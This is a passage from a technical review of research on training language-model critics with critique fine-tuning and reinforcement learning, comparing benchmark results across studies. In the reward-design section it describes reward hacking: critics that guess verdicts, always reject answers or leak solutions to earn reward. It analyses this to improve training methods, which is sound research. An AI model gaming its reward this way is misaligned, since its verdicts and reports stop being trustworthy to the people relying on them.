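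Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tried to separate the two ingredients. In their own method, the model reads a question, its own answer and a critique, and learns to write the teacher's corrected solution. They kept the solutions the same and changed only the critiques:

| Critique in the training input | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Written for this answer | 55.5 | 31.7 |
| The same general remark every time | 54.0 | 26.7 |
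| Written for a different problem | 53.3 | 18.3 |

Relevant critiques raised scores by only 1.5 points on the larger test. They raised scores more on the AMC, but that test has only 40 questions. With this method, at least, models learned something from the critiques that the solutions didn't provide.

Wang, Yue and Chen favour a third explanation, that a model reasons better because it has learned to identify and criticise mistakes. One of the SCFT experiments counts against this. When Wang, Song and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on critiques of wrong answers only, it averaged 60.8, compared with 58.5 before training and 61.7 with the best mix of right and wrong answers. That is about 70% of the best mix's gain, even though a model can't learn when to accept an answer from wrong answers alone. Using two or three times as many confirmed right answers as the best mix didn't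 help either.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the coding agent. GPT-6 Astra labelled each round of 254 recorded attempts as correct, incorrect, mixed or uncertain, and Light and colleagues measured how training changed the probability that the agent would act the same way. After ten updates of ROFT, 32% of the correct rounds and 21% of the incorrect ones had become more probable. Under GRPO, 44% of the correct rounds and 45% of the incorrect ones had. Explaining its attempts seems to have made the agent somewhat more selective about its actions, although most correct and incorrect rounds didn't become more probable under either method.

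A more direct test would train one model on ordinary critiques, a second on the same critiques without their corrections, and a third on critiques with the verdicts reversed. If the third model improved at problem solving as much as the first, learning to judge solutions could not be the reason for the improvement.

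## Does fine-tuning on critiques make a model better at detecting errors?

Fine-tuning on critiques can make a model better at detecting errors, at least when the critiques agree with human labels or known answers. In the clearest case, a 7-billion-parameter model located 22% of first errors before training and 41% after training on about 4,500 critiques, with hardly any more false alarms. That training was meant to produce a critic, whereas critique fine-tuning (CFT) is meant to improve problem solving. The limited evidence on CFT doesn't establish that it improves detection. It is also unclear whether critiques train a critic better than solutions do, because none of these studies compared the two.

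### Self-critique after CFT

Wang, Yue and Chen measured how well their CFT models solve problems and follow instructions, but not how well they find errors in a given solution. In the closest experiment, the CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B critiqued its own answers. In the one-pass method, the model solved a problem, critiqued the solution and corrected it if necessary, all in a single output. In the two-stage method, it judged each solution in a separate step and tried again if it judged the solution incorrect, up to eight times. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers at three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is).

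| Test and temperature | Direct answer | One-pass self-critique | Two-stage self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 0.1 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| MATH, 0.3 | 77.5 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| MATH, 0.6 | 75.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
| Minerva-Math, 0.1 | 38.9 | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| Minerva-Math, 0.3 | 37.7 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Minerva-Math, 0.6 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 34.6 |

Self-critique lowered the score in ten of the twelve comparisons, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. The two-stage results are the most informative about detection. If the model's verdicts were unrelated to correctness, it would discard right and wrong answers at the same rate, and its accuracy would stay about the same. Accuracy fell slightly in five of six cases, so the verdicts seem to have been useless for choosing among the model's own answers.

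The model made both kinds of mistake on one problem. Chandra has four bowls of different colours and four glasses in the same colours, and the question is how many bowl-and-glass pairings are possible. The model approved a solution that allowed only one pairing, even though the question mentions a blue bowl with a yellow glass. It also rejected a solution that gave the correct answer, 16.

These results don't show that CFT failed to improve detection. A model's own errors are often the hardest for it to catch, and the untrained model might have done even worse, but Wang, Yue and Chen didn't run it through the same procedure.

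### Revising another model's answers

Wang, Song and colleagues compared trained and untrained critics when they tested SCFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct first answered the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and got 7 right (23.3%). A critic based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, then critiqued each answer and gave its own final answer.

| Critic | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Final accuracy |
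|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Trained on its own critiques | 4 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques | 6 | 1 | 40.0% |

The trained critics clearly produced better final answers, though the differences amount to only a few problems. It's less clear that they were better at detecting errors. The critic solves 55.6% of these problems by itself before training and 60.2% after SCFT, so a critic that ignored the given answer and solved every problem from scratch would have scored far above 33.3%. Training could have produced the results in the table just by making the critic solve from scratch more often.

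SCFT may well encourage this, because it keeps every critique that ends with the correct answer, even one that never identifies the error. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) saw the same underlying model do something similar without critique training. They told it to stop at the first wrong step and not to give the final answer, but it often continued to the end and gave the correct answer.

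The untrained critic's poor result also depends on the setup. In the experiment by Yang, Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct revised its own answers using critiques from the same untrained critic. Its accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME rose from 6.7% to 15.0%, and no right answer became wrong. Part of SCFT's gain may therefore come from learning to respond to one particular critique prompt.

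Wang, Song and colleagues also report an "effective reflection ratio", which is easy to mistake for a measure of detection. They count the words that signal reflection in each response and calculate

(reflection words in correct responses) / (reflection words in all responses).

For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average ratio rose from 0.38 to 0.43 after SCFT. But the model's accuracy also rose, and if a model used ten such words in every response, the ratio would equal its accuracy. The ratio doesn't depend on whether any of the reflections identified an error.

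### Four critics scored on detection

Other researchers trained models on critiques to detect errors. For MultiCritique, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) pooled critiques from several models in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*. For SCRIT, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model correct solutions and had it write its own training critiques in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. Yang, Chen and colleagues used a larger model as the teacher for DeepCritic. The most recent critic, from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, checks whether a solver has misread a table.

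| Critic | Base model | Who wrote the critiques | Filter | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiCritique | InternLM2-7B-Chat-SFT | Four models | GPT-4 rates each criticism | 24.7 | 75.2 |
| SCRIT | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | The base model | The base model accepts the correction | 37.8 | 45.0 |
| DeepCritic | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Verdicts match human labels | 34.1 | 54.1 |
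| Table critic | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None reported | 69.5 | 78.2 |

The F1 scores come from different tests, so they can't be compared between rows. The first three rows show the effect of supervised training alone, while the table critic's gain also includes the effect of reinforcement learning. MultiCritique has the largest gain, but that gain is among the least informative.

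### DeepCritic and its two stages

Yang, Chen and colleagues began with solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step as right or wrong. They had noticed that models tend to repeat a solver's reasoning and then approve it. To avoid this, they had the teacher critique each step separately, then critique it again, either by using a different method or by looking for flaws in the first critique. The teacher then merged the two critiques into one.

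The researchers kept a solution only if the verdict in the teacher's second critique matched the human label on every step. For 565 of the 4,100 wrong steps that remained, the teacher's first critique had approved the step and the second had rejected it, so the student's training data also included examples of a critic correcting its own verdict.

The critics were tested on six sets of mathematics solutions: the four in ProcessBench, one from PRM800K and one based on GSM8K. The percentages below are simple averages over the six sets.

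| Critic | First errors located | Sound solutions accepted | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 22% | 84% | 34.1 |
| After supervised training | 41% | 82% | 54.1 |
| Then RL with automatic labels | 53% | 79% | 63.5 |
| Then RL with human labels | 57% | 82% | 67.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50% | 87% | 63.4 |

The best version gained 33 points, 20 from supervised training and 13 from reinforcement learning. The researchers didn't try reinforcement learning alone, so we don't know how much it would have helped without the critiques.

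The gain from supervised fine-tuning looks like a real improvement in detection, because the critic located almost twice as many errors while accepting nearly as many correct solutions as before. If it had only become more likely to flag any solution as wrong, it would have rejected many more correct ones. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain either, since taking a majority vote over eight attempts raised the average F1 of the model without fine-tuning by only about 3 points.

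The skill at detecting errors carried over to harder mathematics, though with more false alarms. Supervised training raised F1 by 16 to 25 points on every set, including the two olympiad-level ones. But the share of error-free solutions that the critic accepted fell by 10 points on OlympiadBench and 6 on Omni-MATH, while it rose by 10 on GSM8K. Yang, Chen and colleagues didn't test the critic outside mathematics.

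Feedback from the best version of the critic raised a stronger solver's score on MATH-500 from 77.0% to 82.0%, whereas feedback from the untrained 7-billion-parameter model lowered it to 76.2%. The solver was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. This is good evidence that a small critic can help a solver ten times its size, but it doesn't show how much each of the two training stages contributed.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had no special training as a critic, scored 9 points higher than DeepCritic did after supervised training. Learning to solve problems with long reasoning, which includes checking one's own steps, may therefore improve error detection at least as much as training on critiques does. However, the two models had different starting points and training data, so the comparison can't show which kind of training text improves it more.

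A critic can also locate an error correctly but explain it badly, as in one of the paper's own examples. The problem is to find the smallest sum of four consecutive positive even integers that is a perfect square. In the solution, x is the first integer, so 4x + 12 = y², and the step marked as wrong is the conclusion that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. The fully trained critic rejects this step on the grounds that y only has to be even.

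But the conclusion is true. If y = 2k, then x = k² − 3, so x is even only if k is odd, which makes both y − 2 and y + 2 multiples of 4. In the smallest case, y = 6 and the integers are 6, 8, 10 and 12, which sum to 36. The solution doesn't justify its conclusion properly, which may be why the step counts as wrong. The critic's objection is false because it ignores the requirement that x be even, but first-error localisation still gives the critic full credit.

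### SCRIT and the value of a reference solution

Tang and colleagues wanted to improve a strong model without a stronger teacher. They collected 665,000 solutions to mathematics problems from seven models. Half of the solutions were wrong. They gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct each solution, along with a different, correct solution to the same problem as a reference. The model noted the main ideas in the reference, critiqued the other solution step by step and wrote a correction.

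The same model then judged whether the correction was fully right, and Tang and colleagues discarded the critique if it wasn't. About half of the critiques passed, but the rate was 92% for GSM8K problems and only 27% for olympiad problems. The final 170,000 examples omit the reference solutions, so the trained critic has to work without them.

This filter is weaker than DeepCritic's comparison with human labels because the model may approve a faulty correction, or may have copied a good correction from the reference without identifying the error. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 examples, the filter still raised F1 for locating errors from 37.2 to 40.2. The untrained model scored 37.8.

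The largest gain that Tang and colleagues report, 10.3 points, comes from their repair benchmark, RealCritic. The gain depended strongly on which solutions the critic saw:

| Solutions to critique | Untrained | After SCRIT |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 39.7 | 50.0 |
| About half wrong | 57.7 | 62.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's own | 61.7 | 62.9 |

When every solution is wrong, a critic can't raise false alarms, so it can score higher just by rejecting more. The 4.4-point gain on the mixed set is more informative, but almost two thirds of it comes from MMLU-STEM, one of the eight question sets. The critic improved little on the base model's own answers, where a useful ability to self-critique would have shown up.

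Tang and colleagues measured detection by average F1 over PRM800K and the four ProcessBench sets, which rose from 37.8 to 45.0. The gain was 7 to 11 points on each ProcessBench set but only 0.9 on PRM800K. These scores aren't comparable with DeepCritic's, because they accepted a location that was one step off and required a correction that leads to a valid solution. They had found critics that picked the right step but were wrong about the mistake. Requiring a correction addresses that problem, but it again mixes detection with problem solving.

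The part of the study most useful for understanding error detection compares three ways to write critiques for the same problems and solutions. In one, the model inserted errors into correct solutions and then critiqued the altered solutions.

| Training critiques | Repair accuracy | F1 for locating errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 37.8 |
| Written without a reference | 55.1 | 38.7 |
| Written with a reference | 58.3 | 45.1 |
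| Critiques of inserted errors | 49.0 | Unstable |

Training the model on critiques it wrote without a reference raised its F1 for locating errors by less than one point, so practice at writing critiques barely helped. The improvement came instead from critiques that contained information the model didn't reliably produce unaided.

Training on inserted errors left the model worse at repair than no training. Tang and colleagues found that the model used to insert the errors mostly produced simple, repetitive ones, such as arithmetic slips and confused variables. Inserted bugs had worked well for CriticGPT, but people wrote those bugs and looked for ones that an existing critic missed.

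The proportion of wrong solutions mattered less. With 10,000 examples, F1 was 38.1 when a quarter of the solutions were wrong, 40.2 when half were, and 41.0 when three quarters were. Some correct solutions may still be necessary, but for this critic they didn't have to make up half the examples.

SCRIT's transfer to science was uneven. Training the critic on mathematics alone raised its average repair score on the mixed science sets from 52.8 to 61.4. Nearly all of that gain came from MMLU-STEM, where the score rose by 23 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, it fell by 1.6 points. Training on 10,000 science critiques raised the science average to 67.4.

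### Pooled critiques and a misleading baseline

Lan and colleagues used four teacher models to try to avoid the flaws of any single one. They gathered 10,700 requests covering 123 kinds of task, with three answers of varying quality to each. GPT-4, Claude-1-instant, Qwen-1.5-72B-Chat and InternLM2-20B-Chat each listed the faults they found in every answer. GPT-4 then sorted the individual criticisms into seven quality categories, removed or changed the flawed ones, and merged the rest.

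Training on the merged critiques raised the F1 for verdicts on CriticBench, the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, from 24.7 to 75.2. Reinforcement learning added only another 0.5 points. But a critic that rejects every answer scores about 68. The untrained model scored so low that it must have accepted most of the flawed answers, and most of the 50-point gain could come from rejecting more often. The trained critic's lead of about 7 points over blanket rejection does require some ability to tell correct answers from flawed ones.

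Comparing the results with those from other training data is more informative than comparing them with the starting score. When Lan and colleagues trained the same model on critiques from the earlier Auto-J collection, it scored 67.8, almost exactly what it would score by rejecting everything. When they trained it on UltraFeedback, which is more than eight times as large as their own collection, MultiCritique, it scored 58.7. The source and quality of the critiques affect what a critic learns. Adding more MultiCritique data brought little further benefit after about 12,000 examples.

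Pooling critiques from the four teacher models contributed little. On CriticEval, where GPT-4 grades critiques from 1 to 10, a model trained on the pooled critiques scored 5.17, compared with 5.07 for one trained only on GPT-4-Turbo's critiques and 4.84 for one trained only on the weakest teacher's. GPT-4 also helped write and select the training material, so the trained model's scores may partly reflect its imitation of GPT-4's style.

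The gains extended to all five kinds of question in CriticBench. But the training data also covered many kinds of task, so this is weaker evidence of transfer than gains on a subject outside that data would be.

### A small critic for misread tables

Yang, Zhu and colleagues studied a narrower kind of error, in which a solver may quote the wrong cell of a table or leave out a row when listing the relevant ones. In one of their examples, a model mistook the name of an organisation for the name of an award. A critic can often find such errors by comparing the text with the table, so finding them tests careful reading more than advanced knowledge.

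The training data came from one solver, Qwen3-8B, answering questions from one dataset, WikiTableQuestions (WTQ). Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged each segment of the answers, and the researchers balanced the data between segments with and without errors. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 2,000 of these judgements, then used reinforcement learning on another 5,712 examples.

The paper doesn't report a score for the supervised stage alone. It describes that stage mainly as preparation, because reinforcement learning without it led the critic to produce badly formatted verdicts. The gain in F1 from 69.5 to 78.2 therefore can't be credited to critiques alone. The test set has equal numbers of flawed and sound segments, so a critic that labeled every segment as flawed would score 66.7, only 2.8 points below the untrained model.

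This study gives better evidence of transfer than the others. The critic was trained on only one combination of solver and dataset, and it improved on all nine combinations of the three solvers and three datasets tested. The datasets include FinQA, which uses financial tables, and the solvers include Llama 4 Scout, which wasn't trained to reason at length. However, Sonnet 3.7 labelled both the training and the test data, so the critic may have learned some of Sonnet's mistakes. In a manual check, Sonnet's labels were about 93% accurate when it had the correct answer to the question, as it did for the test set.

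Another version of the critic was trained on errors inserted by simple rules. It improved on data from the solver or dataset used in training, but got worse on FinQA and on Llama 4 Scout's answers. Together with SCRIT's results, this suggests that training on automatically inserted errors does not prepare a critic well for natural ones.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues also used the critic while solvers worked, asking for a new attempt whenever it detected an error. This resembles the two-stage self-critique that lowered the CFT model's scores, but here accuracy rose for every solver on every dataset. On WTQ, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 77.1% to 78.3%, Llama 4 Scout's from 55.7% to 58.5%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's from 49.5% to 54.0%. The critic's verdicts were evidently useful even though it was smaller than all three solvers, but they helped the most accurate solver least.

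### A clean test of critiques against solutions

These studies show that training on suitable critiques can improve error detection, but not that critiques are necessary. Training on solutions might teach the same skill by improving the model's mathematics. To test this, researchers could train two copies of one base model, one to write solutions and the other to write critiques, using the same problems, the same teacher and the same total number of target tokens. They would then score both copies and the untrained model on solving new problems and on locating the first error in a solution.

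Several details would affect the result:

- Both copies should see the same input, a problem and somebody's answer to it. Otherwise only the critique-trained copy would have practised reading other solvers' work.
- The critiques should stop at the first error. If they go on to give a full correction, they're partly solutions.
- Both copies need the same short lesson in how to report a location. Without such a lesson, the table critic produced malformed verdicts during reinforcement learning, and a benchmark could count verdicts like these as failures of detection.
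- The test should use natural errors, some of them by solvers stronger than the base model, and should not supply the correct answers.
- The researchers should report located errors and accepted sound solutions separately.

The test set would also have to be large enough. With 1,000 flawed solutions and a location rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points for each copy's rate and about 2.2 points for the difference between the copies. A gap of 5 points would then be fairly convincing, though repeating the training several times would make it more convincing.

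If the critique-trained copy located many more errors than the other copy but solved no more problems, training on critiques would be improving detection specifically. If both copies improved equally at detection, better problem solving would be the simpler explanation. Critique fine-tuning might also produce a model that solves more problems but is no better at finding errors.

Among studies of solving, Wang, Yue and Chen came closest to this design. They held the base model, questions and teacher constant, so they would only have needed to test the resulting models on a benchmark such as ProcessBench. Wang, Song and colleagues trained on equal numbers of critiques and solutions, but tested only the critique-trained models as critics. Among studies of error detection, Tang and colleagues came closest. They changed the critiques while holding the problems and the solutions under review constant,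 but did not compare against a model trained to write solutions.

The CFT version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is public, so anyone could run it and its base model on ProcessBench to find out whether CFT improved error detection. Finding out whether the critiques were the reason would also require a matching model trained on solutions.

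## What should reinforcement learning reward in a critic?

The best-tested method is to reward a critic first for correct verdicts, and then also for critiques that lead a solver to a correct refined answer. Reinforcement learning (RL) improves whatever the reward measures, and either reward alone can miss what the researchers wanted. A critic rewarded only for verdicts can reach the right one for an invented reason, and a critic rewarded only for refinements can help a solver improve its answers without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

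### Correct verdicts

The simplest reward is 1 if the critic's verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. In mathematics the label can come from an answer key, so nobody has to write or rate a critique.

A critic can exploit this reward most easily by giving the same verdict every time. If 80% of the training answers are wrong, a critic that always says "wrong" earns 0.8 on average. The imbalance also affects critics that read the answer. Suppose some feature is twice as common in right answers as in wrong ones. If half of all answers are right, an answer with this feature has 2 to 1 odds of being right, so the critic earns more by accepting it. If only 20% are right, the odds fall to 1 to 2 (0.2 × 2 to 0.8), and the critic earns more by rejecting the same answer.

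Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, found that a critic trained on mostly wrong answers tended to reject everything, so they switched to equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, compared this kind of balancing with a change to the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B both to solve problems and to judge its own answers. If p is the share of right answers, the changed reward is

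0.35 / p for accepting a right answer, and 0.35 / (1 − p) for rejecting a wrong one.

When p is 0.2, the two rewards are 1.75 and about 0.44. A critic that always says "wrong" earns 0.35 on average, and so does one that always says "right". In general, the average reward is 0.7 times the critic's balanced accuracy, so a critic gains nothing by favouring the more common verdict. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the critic's accuracy was 74.9% without either remedy, 77.4% with the changed reward, and 78.6% when it was trained on one right and one wrong answer to each question.

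The imbalance can also go the other way. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a model that checks answers sentence by sentence, and 86.86% of the sentences in its data were correct. It reports that an extra reward for catching mistakes helped stop the model from favouring approval. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), which trains one model to reason and to judge its own steps, reports no collapse into a single verdict. The model flagged 23% of steps, close to the estimated true share of 19.1%, but a critic that flagged 23% of steps at random would match it equally well.

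Balancing correct and incorrect answers doesn't stop a critic from guessing. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists true-or-false verification among the tasks where shortcuts arise naturally, because there are so few possible outputs. A guess is still right half the time, and the chain of thought around it can look reasonable. When the guess is right, the reward reinforces it along with any fault the critic invented to support it.

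Yang, Wang and colleagues also found that training a critic to solve problems improved its verdicts. The critic's accuracy was 73.8% after RL on critiques alone and 78.6% after RL on both tasks. Some apparent skill at judging may therefore be skill at solving. Their main comparison doesn't include a verdict score for the model trained only to solve, so it doesn't show how much the critiques contributed.

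### Successful refinements

A reward can instead depend on what a solver does with the critique. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in CTRL, a method for training critics of computer programs. A solver writes a program, the critic reviews it, and the solver revises it. The critic's reward is 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

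The solver and critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and training changed only the critic. The model first wrote critiques using hints from running the programs, such as error messages. SFT then trained it to write such critiques without the hints, and RL followed. The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, as percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled | Correct at the end |
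|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 7.9 |
| Untrained | 2.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| After SFT | 3.5 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| After SFT and RL | 4.7 | 0.9 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9 | 2.1 | 10.7 |

About two thirds of RL's improvement over SFT came from breaking fewer programs that were already correct. The critic broke 38% of them after SFT and 11% after RL. Five rounds of critique and revision raised the final score to 16.2%.

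The critic's verdicts hardly improved during RL. Xie and colleagues measured them by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong programs. SFT raised macro F1 from 61.2 to 68.6, and RL then raised it only to 69.1. Training with the refinement reward evidently improved the critic's advice but did little to improve its ability to tell which programs were wrong.

The gains were also uneven. With GPT-4o as the solver, the trained critic raised the CodeContests score from 20.6% to 23.0%. But on LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, GPT-4o scored lower with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

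Like any repair score, this reward measures the critique only indirectly, and it gives the critic a reason to hand over the answer. Xie and colleagues' prompt tells the critic not to provide direct solutions, but the reward doesn't penalize them. In one of their examples, a program is given which neighbours in a circle of numbers are equal and has to decide whether any set of numbers fits. The critic says in general terms that the program mishandles the circle, then describes a complete method, which is to group the positions linked by equality and check that no unequal pair falls into the same group. A solver could follow this plan without identifying what was wrong with its program, and the critic would earn the same reward if its complaint were false.

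*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) has a possible remedy, designed for a model that rewrites questions to draw better reasoning from a solver. Its reward is

(1 if the solver's answer is right) − λ × (1 if the rewritten question gives the answer away).

Another model detects giveaways by measuring how predictable the right answer is before and after the rewriting, and the penalty applies if the difference passes a threshold. The threshold for a critic would have to be set carefully, because a critique that correctly explains an error also makes the right answer more predictable.

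Some tasks have no pass or fail, only better and worse results. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) rewards critiques according to preferences between the refinements they lead to, which avoids judging the critiques directly. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains critics for AI agents and gives more credit for improvements near the top of the scale. If a score between 0 and 1 rises from s₀ to s₁, the reward is the integral of 1 / (1 − s + η), where η is a constant. This works out as

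ln[(1 − s₀ + η) / (1 − s₁ + η)].

When η is close to 0, a rise in score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns a reward of 0.69, while a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 earns 0.06. This encourages a critic to look for subtle flaws in good work, but it also magnifies any scorer errors on such work.

### The price of a spoiled answer

Researchers who reward refinements must decide how to weigh repairing a wrong answer against spoiling a right one. Suppose a solver gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. Critic A leads to 15 repairs and 6 spoiled answers, which leaves 69 right. Critic B leads to 20 repairs and 12 spoiled answers, which leaves only 68 right, even though B led to more repairs.

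Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested three rewards that treat these critics differently:

| Reward | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each right refinement | 69 | 68 |
| 1 for each repair, −1 for each spoiled answer | 9 | 8 |
| 1 for each repair, 0.2 for each right answer that stays right | 25.8 | 29.6 |

B scores higher under the last reward, even though it is the worse critic overall. A repair earns 1 and a spoiled answer loses only 0.2, so a critic gains by urging changes as long as it repairs more than one answer for every five it spoils. In preliminary experiments on GSM8K, this reward made the critic too aggressive. It repaired more answers but did not spoil fewer.

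The other two rewards made the critic too conservative. It turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but corrected few more wrong answers than before. Leaving answers alone is fairly safe on GSM8K, where this solver already got 66% right. The two rewards had similar effects because they differ by a constant for any given answer, so they rank critiques of that answer identically.

Xi and colleagues traced both problems to the critic's verdicts. As training went on, each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

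### Verdicts first, then refinements

Their solution, Critique-RL, trains the critic in three steps while the solver stays fixed:

1. SFT on 6,000 critiques teaches the critic the basic task.
2. In the first RL stage, the critic earns 1 for each correct verdict. A penalty discourages it from drifting far from the SFT model.
3. In the second RL stage, it earns 1 for each right refinement plus β₁ for each correct verdict. The penalty now discourages drifting from the critic that the first RL stage produced.

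The paper gives β₁ as 0.2 in one place and 0.9 in another, but reports that the results aren't sensitive to it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. In each pair, the first figure is the percentage of right answers after refinement, and the second is the percentage of correct verdicts. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
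| After SFT | 51.8 and 67.6 | 78.8 and 79.4 | 59.5 and 68.7 |
| RL with CTRL | 53.9 and 71.4 | 81.4 and 83.4 | 65.0 and 71.7 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 and 85.2 | 87.7 and 90.4 | 65.8 and 78.1 |

The verdict scores are plain accuracy, so a critic that approved everything would score 75.7% on GSM8K. The SFT critic scores barely above that, while Critique-RL scores well above it. On MATH, adding the verdict to the reward increased correct verdicts to 85.2%, compared with 71.4% for the refinement reward alone.

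Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method, using the smaller Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version | MATH | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 and 82.8 | 56.7 and 69.9 |
| No first RL stage | 47.6 and 79.7 | 53.9 and 66.5 |
| No second RL stage | 45.9 and 78.7 | 54.7 and 68.2 |
| No protection of verdicts in the second stage | 47.3 and 77.7 | 53.5 and 61.6 |

The last row shows that the second stage has to keep rewarding verdicts. Without the verdict reward and the penalty for drifting, the share of correct verdicts on AQuA fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6%. The order of training matters less. Skipping the first stage lowered final accuracy on MATH by only 1 point, and that drop may be due to less training, since repeating both stages raised the full method's score to 51.0%. Differences of 2 or 3 points on AQuA are only a handful of questions.

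A solver could also use the extra computation to answer several times and take a vote. Xi and colleagues tested this on MATH with the 7B solver trained directly with RL. Voting scored 52.4% with 3 answers per problem and 56.8% with 12, still below the 58.4% that Critique-RL reached with one answer, one critique and one refinement.

The critic's skill transferred poorly to harder material. On TheoremQA, which covers university-level mathematics, physics, engineering and finance, a stronger solver got 21.6% of the questions right. The Critique-RL critic judged 51.1% of its answers correctly, compared with 24.4% for the SFT critic. But a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.4%. Even if the Critique-RL critic rejected every right answer, it must have accepted at least a third of the wrong ones. Final accuracy was 30.4% with this critic and 29.8% with the SFT critic, so the better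 verdicts made little difference.

Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, used a similar sequence but got different results from the verdict stage. Their reward is

(1 if the verdict is right) + λ × (share of refinements that are right),

where the second part counts only if the original answer was wrong and the critic rejected it. They set λ to 0 for 600 steps, then to 1 for another 300. The table shows the percentage of right answers after refinement, with both solver and critic based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

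| Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained critic | 14.5 | 13.7 | 45.8 |
| SFT | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 |
| SFT, then RL on verdicts | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 |
| The same, then more RL on verdicts | 19.6 | 21.7 | 53.6 |
| The same, then RL on verdicts and refinements | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 |

Comparing the last two rows separates the effect of the refinement reward from the effect of longer training. The refinement reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points, roughly a fifth of the improvement since SFT, and the rest came from rewarding verdicts. In a second critic, based on a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the last stage added 1.2 points on AIME 2025 and nothing on the other two sets. In Critique-RL, by contrast, most of the gain on MATH came from the second stage.

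The verdict stage may have had a larger effect in RefCritic because the critic learned to reason at length. Its average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during RL. It may be solving the problem itself and including the solution in its critique. Tang, Xiang and colleagues screened the SFT examples for leaked solutions, but their RL reward does not penalize critiques that leak them.

The formula also biases the critic toward rejecting answers. When λ is 1, rejecting a wrong answer can earn up to 2, while accepting a right one earns 1. If refinement fixes half of the wrong answers, the critic maximizes its expected reward by rejecting any answer with more than a 40% chance of being wrong, even if the answer is probably right.

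RefCritic also provides direct evidence that critics can learn to locate the wrong step from labels that cover only whole solutions. On ProcessBench, average F1 rose from 49.7 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to 68.0 for the critic trained from it. For the critic based on the reasoning model, it rose from 68.8 to 77.1. These gains include the effect of SFT, which the comparison does not measure separately.

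### Changes between right and wrong

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, reward changes between two answers from the same model. They train a solver to respond well to criticism, so their model never learns to write critiques of other models' work. The solver answers a science question, receives a stock remark that challenges the answer, supports it or asks for a check, and answers again. The reward depends on both answers:

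| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |

Under these weights, critic A from the 100-answer example would receive a reward of 15 + 32.4 − 6 − 2.5 = 38.9, and critic B would receive 20 + 28.8 − 12 − 2 = 34.8. Correcting a wrong answer raises the reward by 1.1, and making a right answer wrong lowers it by 1.6. Urging changes therefore increases the reward only if it corrects about three answers for every two it makes wrong.

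Even Qwen3-max, a much larger model than the ones trained here, lost accuracy in this setting. On biomedical questions, it changed 7.0% of its answers from right to wrong after the remarks and 4.7% from wrong to right. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on their reward and measured the effect of each part of it, averaged over chemistry, biomedicine and earth science. The figures are percentages of all questions.

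| Version | Repaired | Spoiled | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.8 | 2.7 | 45.4 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9 | 3.7 | 45.0 |
| Reward that separates the four outcomes | 7.5 | 3.3 | 50.1 |
| With the weights above | 7.3 | 2.2 | 51.2 |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1 | 1.7 | 53.0 |
| With a separate model that settles the final answer | 13.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 |

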